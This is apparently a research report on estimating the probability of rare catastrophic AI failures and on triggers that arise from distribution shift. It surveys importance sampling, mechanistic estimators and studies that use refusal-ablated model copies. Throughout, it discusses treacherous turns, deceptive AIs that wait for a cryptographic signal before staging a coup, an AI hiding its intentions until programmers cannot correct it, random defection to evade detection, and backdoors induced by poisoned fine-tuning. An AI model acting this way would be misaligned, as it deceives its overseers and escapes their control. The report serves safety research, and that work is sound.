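# Ordinary distribution shift as an unplanned trigger for catastrophic AI behavior

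## Estimating the probability of a failure that testing has not shown

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested an AI system and the inputs the system later meets. A failure rate measured on one range of inputs may not hold outside it, so a system that never failed in testing can still fail badly on other inputs. Much of the worry in AI safety concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Goal misgeneralization does not require such a plan. The system has learned a goal slightly different from the intended one and pursues it competently. The difference can stay hidden until a new tool, a new capability or a change in the world creates a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions.

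In both cases developers would like to know how likely the bad behavior is before they have seen it. Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a certain output when that output is too rare to appear in any feasible number of test runs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give reasons to care about outputs that never appeared in training. A system may run far more often in deployment than in training, so even a very rare output may occur. A shift in the inputs may also make the rare output common, because an attacker chose the input or because of goal misgeneralization. Wu and Hilton single out deceptive alignment as a particularly challenging case.

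A toy case from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) fixes the terms. The center is a nonprofit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. Its example is a powerful engineering assistant, M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A second procedure, the catastrophe detector C, looks at the action and returns 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The input distribution D is the rule that says how likely each project description is. The quantity to estimate is

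Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

The failure probability is how often the detector would output 1 on the assistant's answers to project descriptions drawn from D. It depends on D, so the same assistant can have a different failure probability under a different D.

The center reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable rather than catastrophic. The center also assumes that developers can use C while training M but cannot practically run it on every output afterwards. If they could, they would be able to block whatever C flagged, and the problem would mostly go away.

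Nobody has built a C that works as the example requires. By default, the center imagines C as a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time to think than M, can question M about each part of its proposal, can run experiments, and flags whatever it does not understand. M might produce a harmful action that C cannot recognize, in which case the estimate could be correct and still miss the danger. Some harmless actions might also trigger C, as adversarial images fool image classifiers, and these false alarms could outnumber the real ones. The center thinks good estimation methods are more likely than a usable C to be unachievable, and it has worked on estimation first.

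### What clean test runs leave open

Suppose testers run the assistant on 10,000 project descriptions from D and the detector never fires. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, the chance of a clean record is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5 percent. If the true rate is one in a trillion, the chance is 99.999999 percent. The clean record is almost as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so a tester who began with even odds between them would finish at about 52 to 48 in favor of the lower rate.

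Over a billion requests, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 10,000 catastrophes, while a rate of one in a trillion would carry about a one in a thousand chance of producing even one. At 95 percent confidence, 10,000 clean runs exclude only rates above roughly three in 10,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, testers would need about 300,000 runs at the higher rate and about three trillion at the lower.

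*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a lock that opens on a single combination. Someone who guesses that the probability of opening it is zero has done no work, yet the guess has a very small absolute error. An estimator of rare events therefore has to get the order of magnitude right, since a small absolute error doesn't show that it is any better than guessing zero.

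Sampling-based estimation tries to find the order of magnitude of the failure probability by sampling more heavily where failures occur. Its main tool is importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution q that produces failures more often, then gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of that input under the original D. The average of these weights, with every non-failure counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original probability. Suppose one project description in a million mentions a certain rare material, and the assistant fails on half of those and on nothing else. The true rate is one in two million. A tester who suspects the material can draw a sample in which half the descriptions mention it. A quarter of the runs now fail, and each failure has a weight of two in a million, so the average over a few hundred runs is about one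 in two million.

Importance sampling works only if the tester suspects which inputs cause the failure or has a search procedure that finds them. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, so no practical search can find an input that produces a particular output, and importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. Yet anyone who reads the code and recognizes the hash function can easily estimate the probability without ever seeing the failure, because the function's output behaves like a random number. If some bad behavior required the hash to start with 100 zero bits, its probability would be about one in 2¹⁰⁰.

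### Working from the mechanism

Mechanism-based estimation tries to do for a neural network what the reader of the code does for the hash. The Alignment Research Center's first version models the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. It treats the detector C as a neural network too and joins it to M, which gives one network that takes in a project description and outputs 0 or 1. It then describes D in simplified form, by which activations occur at the first layer, how often, and how they vary together. From this it derives an approximate description of the second layer's activations, then the third layer's, and so on to the output. The estimate is the probability that the final description assigns to the output 1, and computing it does not require an input on which the assistant fails.

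The accuracy of the estimate depends on the simplified description of the activations. The crudest choice is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, with a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. A layer's output is usually not Gaussian, even when its input is, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances before moving to the next layer. A richer choice treats the activations as a sum of features, which are directions in activation space that represent something recognizable. Each feature is assumed to switch on independently, with its own probability.

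The center's worked example uses features of this kind. Suppose the detector flags an action only if the action's internal representation is too large in 20 specific directions at once, and that for each direction, M has a feature that makes the representation too large. Each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Such an input is too rare to find by sampling, but how often each feature is active is easy to measure.

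Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives a smaller version. A researcher notices three neurons and sees from how they are connected that the bad event would happen if all three fired at once. The researcher may not know what input would cause this, but can still estimate its probability by seeing that the combination is possible and guessing how often each neuron fires.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the features are independent. If a single common cause switched on all 20 features, the true probability would be one in 100, and the estimate would be too low by 38 orders of magnitude. If the features came in ten pairs that always fire together, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰. The rule is to presume independence only until one finds a reason against it, and then to include that reason in the calculation.

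A logic puzzle that the center uses for another purpose shows the rule at work on a scale where one can check the answer. Take five yes-or-no variables, each set by a coin flip, and three conditions that must all hold:

- x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true
- x₂ is false, or x₃ is true, or x₅ is false
- x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true

Each condition fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables, so each holds with probability 7/8. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.67, but the correct figure is 20 settings out of 32, or 0.625. The two figures differ because no two conditions can fail together. Any two share a variable with opposite signs (the first fails only when x₃ is true, the second only when x₃ is false). Someone who notices this from reading the conditions can add the three failure probabilities to get 3/8, then subtract from 1 to get exactly 5/8,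 without trying any of the 32 settings.

In real networks, the hard part is noticing such structure, and the center acknowledges two fundamental flaws in the layer-by-layer scheme. The first is that the description of a layer includes which values occur but not how the network computed them. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. The output is always 1, but a layer-by-layer estimate gives a probability of 0.5 because it loses the connection between the results and treats them as separate coin flips.

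The second flaw is that a probability distribution over activations is too rigid. If the distribution includes only combinations of activations that some real input could produce, the estimate is exact for some set of inputs, so it can be above zero only if a failing input exists. This rules out an estimate of half of one in N, which would be sensible when a single failing input may or may not exist. Including impossible combinations as well makes the estimate inaccurate for any network that checks its own consistency. The center suggests tracking summary quantities instead, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

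The center also conceded in 2024 that in its experiments the approach had not yet beaten importance sampling.

### The first direct comparison

Those experiments became Wu and Hilton's paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They needed to know the true probabilities, so they used a small version of the problem. M was a transformer language model with one, two or four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word), picked in advance, as the most likely next token. D was one of eight artificial recipes for producing text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words or random Spanish words. Each recipe drew every token independently of the rest.

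They ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get the true rates. For most combinations of model and recipe, they then chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited every estimation method to 2¹⁶ model runs, about 65,000, in which plain sampling would usually not produce a given target token even once.

Two of the methods are importance samplers. One makes an input token more likely to be sampled the more it pushes the model, on average, toward the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, swapping one token at a time, so it can pick up effects that depend on combinations of tokens. The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, saves the activations just before the output for each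 sampled input and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimated one: r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too high costs about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, so the loss punishes false reassurance harder. These are the averages over the eight recipes, where lower is better:

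| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers outperformed the decomposition method, which beat both of them in only one of the 24 pairings of a model with a recipe, on Spanish tokens in the one-layer model. Its lead over a constant guess also shrank as the models grew, while the random walk kept its lead. With many more samples than the budget allowed, the decomposition method improved for a while and then leveled off, still behind the importance samplers. Wu and Hilton conclude that the presumption of independence was a poor one in these networks.

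This counts somewhat less against mechanism-based estimation in general than the table suggests. The decomposition method uses only the last hidden layer, and Hilton has since said he hopes for methods that make much more use of the layers in between. He also finds the line between the two kinds of method a little arbitrary, since the importance samplers use gradients, which also come from inside the model. On the other hand, the scoring helped every method. Before computing the loss, Wu and Hilton used the known probabilities of other tokens to fit a correction to each method's raw estimates, and nobody estimating the probability of a real catastrophe will have such known probabilities.

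The setting also differs greatly from that of the engineering assistant. A developer worried about a single output token could filter it out, but the behaviors of concern take many steps. Drawing input tokens independently mainly restricts the importance samplers. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the two activation-based methods would run unchanged on any other input distribution.

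### Newer estimators and the inputs they cover

Several groups have since worked on the problem, most of them on a slightly different version of it. A language model in ordinary use picks its words partly at random, so chance affects the reply it produces as well as the prompt it receives. Wu and Hilton removed the randomness in the replies and studied the variation in prompts, whereas most of the 2026 work fixes the prompt and studies how the replies vary.

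*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is the exception. It studies the same problem as Wu and Hilton, estimating the probability of rare outputs over a distribution of prompts, for probabilities of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Its estimator breaks the rare event into a sequence of less rare steps and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each step from the one before, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. The paper also introduces a family of scoring rules that, unlike Wu and Hilton's loss, stay finite when an estimator returns exactly zero.

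*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model replies harmfully to a given query. The paper uses 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but among 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of them. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that pushes it away from refusing. They sample replies from the copy and reweight each by how likely the original model was to write it. This matches brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴. Although the method uses the model's internals to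 find failures faster, it still estimates their probability by sampling.

Each estimate applies to only one wording of one query. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary, non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the probabilities varied by orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19 percent in the worst paraphrase. They partly address this problem with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which uses the variation in risk across a sample of queries to predict the risk of the worst query in a larger batch. The method worked well when they used 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the other 70 percent. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so both groups contained the same kinds of query, and they did not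 test the method on new kinds.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also work prompt by prompt and use a less safe version of the model. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose ability to refuse has been removed, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request. As the original model's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. Extending that line gives an estimate for the original model without anyone having to observe it comply. For example, if the rate is one in ten at a share of 0.4, one in 100 at 0.6 and one in 1,000 at 0.8, the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000.

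The figure of 30 in the title comes from a test of how well the method ranks prompts by risk. Among prompts from the HarmBench benchmark with no compliance in 100 attempts, the method had to separate those with at least one compliance in 100,000 attempts from those with none. It did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts. The ranking could be good even if every estimate were off by the same large factor. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line is only an empirical regularity and may not hold elsewhere.

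In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply methods from statistical physics. Their main study uses a very small model trained on children's stories and a single prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. The rare events are continuations that are unusually hard to read or unusually improbable. Their sampler keeps the beginning of a continuation, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors more extreme results. With about 400 million generated tokens for each quantity, they reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with the same number of tokens. For extending the analysis from one prompt to the many that users write, they point to a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues, who extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to a much larger one.

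This month's *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and needs no unsafe copy. The method periodically shifts its sampling budget to the partial texts that look most likely to end in the rare event. Here too, the probability being estimated appears to reflect only the randomness in the model's choice of words.

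All of these are sampling methods or closely related to them. The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile gone back to simpler networks to get mechanism-based methods right. As Hilton explains it, the center's working conjecture is that for anything random sampling can estimate, some mechanistic procedure can estimate it at least as well if given a hint about the network's structure. The hint matters for cases like backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave on a secret signal, because no efficient procedure is guaranteed to find them without help.

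In May 2026 the center reported a first clear success in the post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* and the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The task is to estimate the average output of a random (that is, untrained) multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a basic kind of neural network, when its inputs are Gaussian noise. The center's procedure passes an approximate distribution through the layers, much like the 2024 scheme. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, even though it never runs the network. The center's related work, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, reports methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including random logic puzzles of the kind shown above.

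There is now a proof of concept that reasoning from the mechanism can beat sampling, but it covers only inputs that are pure noise. The paper leaves trained networks as an open problem. They are harder because training fills them with structure that an estimator must first find. The paper also leaves open how to handle an input distribution given only as a set of examples, with no formula. A deployed assistant's D is available only in that form, if anyone has it at all.

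### A forecast and a training target

People estimate this probability for two purposes, which have different requirements. One is to forecast real risk. A developer who estimates 10⁻⁹ per request and expects a billion requests is predicting about one catastrophe. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, the developer could face anything from a one percent chance of a catastrophe to a hundred catastrophes, and the decision to release the system depends on which is closer to the truth. A forecast therefore needs the right order of magnitude, and D has to resemble the inputs the system will actually receive.

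The other purpose of estimating the probability is to reduce it. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, developers can lower it by gradient descent like any other training loss. They can also use it to choose between candidate models. A constant error does no harm for either use, because an estimate that is always 100 times too high still falls when the true probability falls. D can also be unrealistic and include any number of situations that will never happen, as long as it gives the dangerous inputs enough weight for the estimator to detect them.

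This second use explains why the Alignment Research Center has stayed with the approach that performed worse in 2024. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate means finding inputs that cause the failure and training the model on them, which is the adversarial training developers already do. It fails when the search can't find such inputs. An estimate from activations doesn't depend on finding them, so training the model to lower that estimate could in principle remove a behavior that no red team has provoked.

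Training a model to lower its estimated failure rate demands more of the estimator than forecasting does. Gradient descent lowers the estimate in whatever way is easiest, which may mean leaving the behavior alone and shifting the computation into a form that the estimator misreads. The network that computes the same function twice is an example of such a form, since its true rate was 1 and its estimate was 0.5. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which describes the Alignment Research Center's current plan, therefore calls for an estimator that is robust against adversaries, and for training the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. The work of May 2026 includes a demonstration of training against a mechanistic estimate, but no one has yet shown this on a language model like those that Angell and colleagues tested.

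## Planned and unplanned triggers

Every failing input counts toward a failure probability in the same way, whatever causes the failure. The engineering assistant might propose a doomsday device because it has been waiting for a certain kind of project, or because a project made possible an option it had never considered. The probability could be the same either way, but only the waiting assistant already has a plan when developers test it, so an estimator has different things to look for in the two cases.

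A trigger is an input condition under which an otherwise well-behaved model acts catastrophically. A trigger is planned if, when developers test the system or estimate its failure rate, the system already represents the condition as one under which it will change its behavior. An unplanned trigger is one that neither the system nor anyone else chose or foresaw. It arises from an ordinary distribution shift, such as when the system is given a new tool.

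These definitions don't cover every trigger. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger of the attacker's choosing. That trigger isn't unplanned, because the attacker chose it, but it isn't planned in this sense either, because the model need not represent it as an occasion to do anything. If a developer correctly guesses that a new tool will bring out bad behavior, that trigger is also no longer unplanned, and the developer can test for it.

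### Deliberate acts without a plan

A person who finds a wallet in the street, looks around and keeps the money acts deliberately, because they weigh the alternatives and know what they are doing. But they didn't leave home intending to keep a wallet. If someone had asked them at breakfast whether they were planning a theft, they could have truthfully said no, while a pickpocket would have had to lie to give the same answer.

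An AI system might competently choose a harmful action when the chance appears, without any earlier thought of doing so. Its good behavior in testing would then have involved no pretense.

The Alignment Research Center bases its case for estimation on deliberate action and says less about planning. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident. If a working doomsday device took 50 correct design choices, and a random slip got each one right one time in ten, slips would produce the device at a rate of 10⁻⁵⁰. An estimator therefore only has to detect that the model might deliberately act catastrophically under some conditions, and doesn't need to measure how often a benign model fails by accident. The center is discussing deceptive systems, but the description also fits a model that would decide on the spot to cause harm.

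An example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano can illustrate both planned and unplanned triggers. Suppose aliens controlled human evolution to breed mathematicians, then took some humans out and gave them alien math problems. Behavioral tests might suggest that these humans always solve the problems faithfully. In fact they solve them because they expect to die otherwise, and they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. If somebody leaves a door open, that is a planned trigger for a prisoner who has spent months learning the guards' routine. It is an unplanned trigger for a prisoner who had never thought about escape until then.

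General intentions make this distinction harder to apply. A pickpocket can plan to steal without knowing whose wallet he will take, and a system might intend to seize power whenever it safely can without knowing what the opportunity will look like. Suppose a security flaw that nobody expected then gives it one, and the system was already checking its inputs for safe opportunities. It seems best to count this trigger as planned, because the intention and the check both existed beforehand.

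### The two conditions in symbols

Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on a website for technical explanations, gives a semi-formal version of a similar distinction. A context disaster happens when an AI looks beneficial while it is weak or has few options, and becomes harmful after it gains capability. Yudkowsky writes two forms of it in a single notation. He calls them "more options, more problems" and the "treacherous turn". The symbols are these:

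- V is what people truly value, written as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number). V = 0 is the value of never running the AI, so a positive number means that running it did good and a negative one that it did harm.
- U is the AI's own utility function.
- t is an earlier time and u a later one.
- Pₜ and Pᵤ are the probabilities that the AI assigns to events at those times. Qₜ is the probabilities that its programmers assign at time t.
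- π is a policy, meaning a way of acting. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies that the AI can understand and invent at time t, and Π₂ is the wider set at time u.
- E[V | π; Pₜ] is the value of V that someone with the probabilities Pₜ would expect if the AI followed policy π.
- π₁ is the best policy in Π₁ that the AI has figured out how to achieve, where "best" means the highest expected U according to Pₜ. π₂ is the best policy in Π₂ by the same standard, according to Pᵤ.

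"More options, more problems" occurs when all three of these hold:

- E[V | π₁; Qₜ] > 0
- E[V | π₁; Pₜ] > 0
- E[V | π₂; Pᵤ] < 0

At time t the programmers expect the AI's chosen policy to be good for people, and so does the AI. At time u the AI has more to choose from, and it picks a policy that it expects to be bad for people. A treacherous turn differs only in the middle line:

- E[V | π₁; Qₜ] > 0
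- E[V | π₁; Pₜ] < 0
- E[V | π₂; Pᵤ] < 0

Here the AI expects the bad outcome from the start, while its programmers still expect a good one.

Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI whose utility function counts smiles. Invented numbers can illustrate how the conditions apply. At first the AI can do its tasks well, which produces 100 smiles and a V of 10, or badly, which produces 20 smiles and a V of −1. It does them well, and everyone expects a V of 10. Later it develops molecular nanotechnology and can cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, which its utility function counts as smiles. The AI takes this new option, which produces an astronomical number of smiles and a V of, say, −1,000. U and the rule for choosing are the same as before, but a different policy now scores highest.

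The last line of each condition refers to what the AI expects, so neither condition covers honest miscalculation. An AI that released a drug it mistakenly believed was safe would do harm without meeting either condition. The smile-maximizer, however, knows that people would hate the result and goes ahead because its utility function gives their opinion no weight. Its act is deliberate in the sense of the previous section, whether or not it had a plan.

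The conditions match the definitions of planned and unplanned triggers only roughly. Suppose the smile-maximizer has already decided to use nanotechnology if it gets the chance, but thinks the probability of getting that chance is one in 1,000. Its current policy then has an expected V of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. Because this is positive, the case doesn't count as a treacherous turn, even though the AI has planned for the trigger. If using nanotechnology had a V of −100,000 instead, the expected V would be about −90, and the same plan would count. An AI could also expect harm without any trigger, if it saw that its everyday work was slowly ruining something people care about and carried on.

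A longer version of the treacherous turn on the same page partly addresses this by splitting V by date. At time t, the AI expects V to be positive over outcomes up to time u but negative over all outcomes, while the programmers expect it to be positive over all outcomes. This version includes the AI's knowledge that things will look fine for a while, and it rules out an AI that does visible harm from the start. But it still describes what the AI forecasts, and the AI need not intend to change its behavior. The report's definitions therefore depend on whether the system represents an occasion for acting differently.

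The notation also assumes that human desire is coherent and that the AI has a consistent utility function, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Only the set of policies widens in this notation, so it doesn't neatly cover a shift that changes the results of an old policy without adding a new one.

In a treacherous turn, an AI's early good behavior gives an observer almost no information about its goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone who promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because an altruist and a con man would both provide them. The smile-maximizer's early record is just as uninformative, though the AI isn't conning anyone, because an AI that wants smiles and an AI that wants people to be happy both do their tasks well while they have few options.

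### The definitions applied to cases

Hilton describes a model that infers the current year on every input, using clues such as the dates on newspaper articles. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. Hilton offers this as a case of deceptive alignment, which would make 2032 a planned trigger. This trigger is hard to test for because changing the dates may not be enough. An intelligent model might detect that other details, such as the name of the president, don't fit the new date, and infer that someone is testing it.

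The behavior alone doesn't settle how to classify the case, though. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately tried to build a date trigger by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each under a system message such as "Today is 2031-07-04." If this had worked perfectly, the model would have looked from the outside much like Hilton's, with its conduct changing on a certain date. But the researchers chose the date, and there is no reason to think the model was waiting for it. The misbehavior was only weakly tied to the trigger until they added a term to the training objective that confined it.

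The prime factors of RSA-2048 make a clearer case. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has yet published. Finding the primes is far beyond present computers, but anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI commits itself to behaving well until it sees the correct factors, and then stages a coup. Testers can't fake this signal, since a random guess at a prime of the right size would succeed less than once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. The trigger is clearly planned, because the primes give the AI no new capability and matter only because it has decided to act on them. The Alignment Research Center mentions a cryptographic puzzle of this kind as one trigger an AI could choose, and a forecast of the future "based on arcane sociological principles" as another.

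The same event can be a planned trigger for one AI system and an unplanned trigger for another, depending on whether the system predicted it. Suppose a system that maximizes smiles gets access to nanotechnology and causes a disaster. The trigger is unplanned if the system had never thought about nanotechnology, but planned if it had predicted the technology and been waiting for it. The event and the disaster are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which kind of trigger it was by studying the distribution shift alone.

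A model that errs at random has no trigger, because its mistakes don't depend on any condition of the input. The center's argument about complexity implies that these mistakes are very unlikely to combine to cause a catastrophe. A deceptive model can also err at random, by misjudging whether it is still in training and carrying out its plan too early. Its trigger is still planned, and the center hopes to use these rare misjudgments to tell deceptive models from benign ones.

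A footnote in the center's post also describes a model that acts catastrophically at a small constant rate whatever the input. Because the model runs far more often in deployment than in training, it could get through training without a catastrophe and still cause one later. This failure involves no trigger, planned or unplanned, and no distribution shift, since the inputs could be identical in training and deployment. The behavior could still be planned, because a system might work out that acting rarely and at random is the safest way to avoid correction.

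The last case is a system that doesn't think of deceiving anyone until after the shift. In a fable by Yudkowsky, an AI trained to produce smiles gets control of some simple robots and discovers that it can make people smile by tickling them. This is a harmless unplanned trigger. The programmers change the AI's utility function to exclude tickling. Later the AI reads Wikipedia and realizes that heroin would score even better. It remembers the earlier change and understands its programmers well enough to know that they would step in again, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

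From that moment the AI has a planned trigger, so an unplanned trigger can lead to a planned one. Before the AI read about heroin, it had none, and a perfect inspection of its thoughts would have found no deception. Yudkowsky suggests monitoring an AI's thoughts to record its first intention to hide them. In this fable, the monitoring would work only if it were still running when the AI opened the encyclopedia. If the shift comes during deployment, an inspection that ended with testing would miss that intention.

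This is somewhat wider than the usual picture of deceptive alignment. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the term "defection trigger" for an input with clues that the model has left its training environment. The post compares such a model to one with a backdoor, though ordinary training produced it, without an adversary. The trigger depends on the model reasoning carefully about whether it is still in training. In the fable, that reasoning starts late and concerns whether the programmers can still intervene.

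### Triggers that arise by generalization

An arbitrary trigger, such as the digits of a prime in the RSA-2048 example, does not give an AI a new option the way a new technology can, so it works only if the AI has come to attach a meaning to it. Experiments with language models show that training can cause this without anyone choosing the trigger. Researchers call the result an inductive backdoor, a trigger that never occurred in the training data and that the model arrives at by generalizing.

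In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user felt bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 percent of the time when told that the user felt bored on a fishing trip. "How do I make a quick buck?" also drew no misaligned answers, but adding "in the maritime industry" raised the rate to 4.3 percent. On a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention fish or the sea, the model did as well as it had before the training.

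A remark about a fishing trip is about as ordinary as an input can be. Nobody chose it as a trigger, and nothing suggests that the model was withholding bad behavior until it appeared, so it meets most of the definition of an unplanned trigger. It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen it. The researchers knew what was in the training data, and they deliberately tested prompts related to the sea. A developer who didn't know about a few poisoned recipes in a very large dataset would have had no reason to test those prompts.

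Other triggers in the same paper are much harder to guess. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction that makes bad behavior seem requested during training, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under innocent instructions, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The original model and models trained on secure code gave no such answers under the same instructions.

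In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that match Hitler's biography, paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but led others to claim to be Hitler 90 percent of the time, though the models differed only in the random seed used for training. A different training instruction gave much weaker effects. The researchers treat these results as illustrations of what can happen.

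*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports surprising backdoors in models trained with inoculation prompts, found by searching nine categories of system prompt. The paper adds that a proper test should correct for each prompt's effect on a model without fine-tuning, since some prompts may cause odd behavior on their own.

So the borderline case falls mostly on the unplanned side, with two reservations. These researchers put the bad behavior into the training data themselves and were surprised only by the conditions under which it appeared. The models also answered questions badly, but the experiments don't show them pursuing any goal over many steps. An inductive backdoor in a more capable system could look very much like Hilton's date trigger even if the system had planned nothing. Someone who found a branch in the model that depended on the year would still have to find out whether the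 system had planned to act then.

### Benign and malign failure

In 2018, Christiano distinguished benign from malign failures by how the system behaves once it has failed. This distinction is separate from whether the trigger was planned. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs poorly. It may act erratically or do what an outside attacker wants. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano compares benign failures to human incompetence, which can be disastrous when the stakes are high but doesn't systematically work against what people value.

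A planned trigger leads to malign failure almost by definition, since a system has to be competent to wait and then carry out its plan. An unplanned trigger can lead to malign failure or to simple confusion. A new tool might confuse the engineering assistant so that it produces nonsense, or it might offer a more direct way to reach a wrongly learned goal, in which case the assistant produces a very good plan for the wrong thing. The smile-maximizer is an example of unplanned malign failure, which is the subject of the rest of the report. The fishing-trip model is harder to classify. It hadn't lost its general abilities, so it wasn't simply confused, but a few bad answers are little evidence of a goal.

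Christiano admits that the distinction is not always clear, and gives the example of a system that predicts what people prefer and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is an ordinary, benign mistake. But the search will favor strategies that score well on the prediction, including those that score well only because of the mistake. The system then works competently against people's real preferences, though no one planned this.

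He also gives a reason to think that malign failures leave traces in advance. Gradient descent makes a model intelligent only in the parts that do something during training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it has to use a part that already runs on the training data, but under conditions that make that part behave badly. The argument assumes only that the competent machinery had some use in training, not that models fail to generalize. A later forum question, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, quotes and examines this reasoning.

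The argument applies to both planned and unplanned triggers, but what runs during training differs. Hilton's model checks on every input whether the trigger year has arrived, and during training the result is always "not yet". Before it gains nanotechnology, the smile-maximizer just compares its options by how many smiles they produce. That comparison would select the molecular smiley faces if they were among the options, but nothing in the system checks whether they are.

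## Why changed inputs undermine an estimate even without deception

An AI that maximizes smiles and has never thought about nanotechnology has nothing to hide. Its testers could read its every thought, measure its failure rate correctly, and still release a system that later causes a disaster. The argument that this could happen with any wrongly learned goal has four premises:

1. An estimated failure probability holds only for a stated input distribution D.
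2. Deployment will bring inputs that D makes very rare or leaves out, though nobody chose them.
3. On some of these inputs, a model with a wrong goal acts catastrophically.
4. Good behavior on D and a low estimate over D do not rule this out.

If all four hold, a model that has never deceived anyone can pass every test, receive a low and accurate estimate, and then act catastrophically in deployment.

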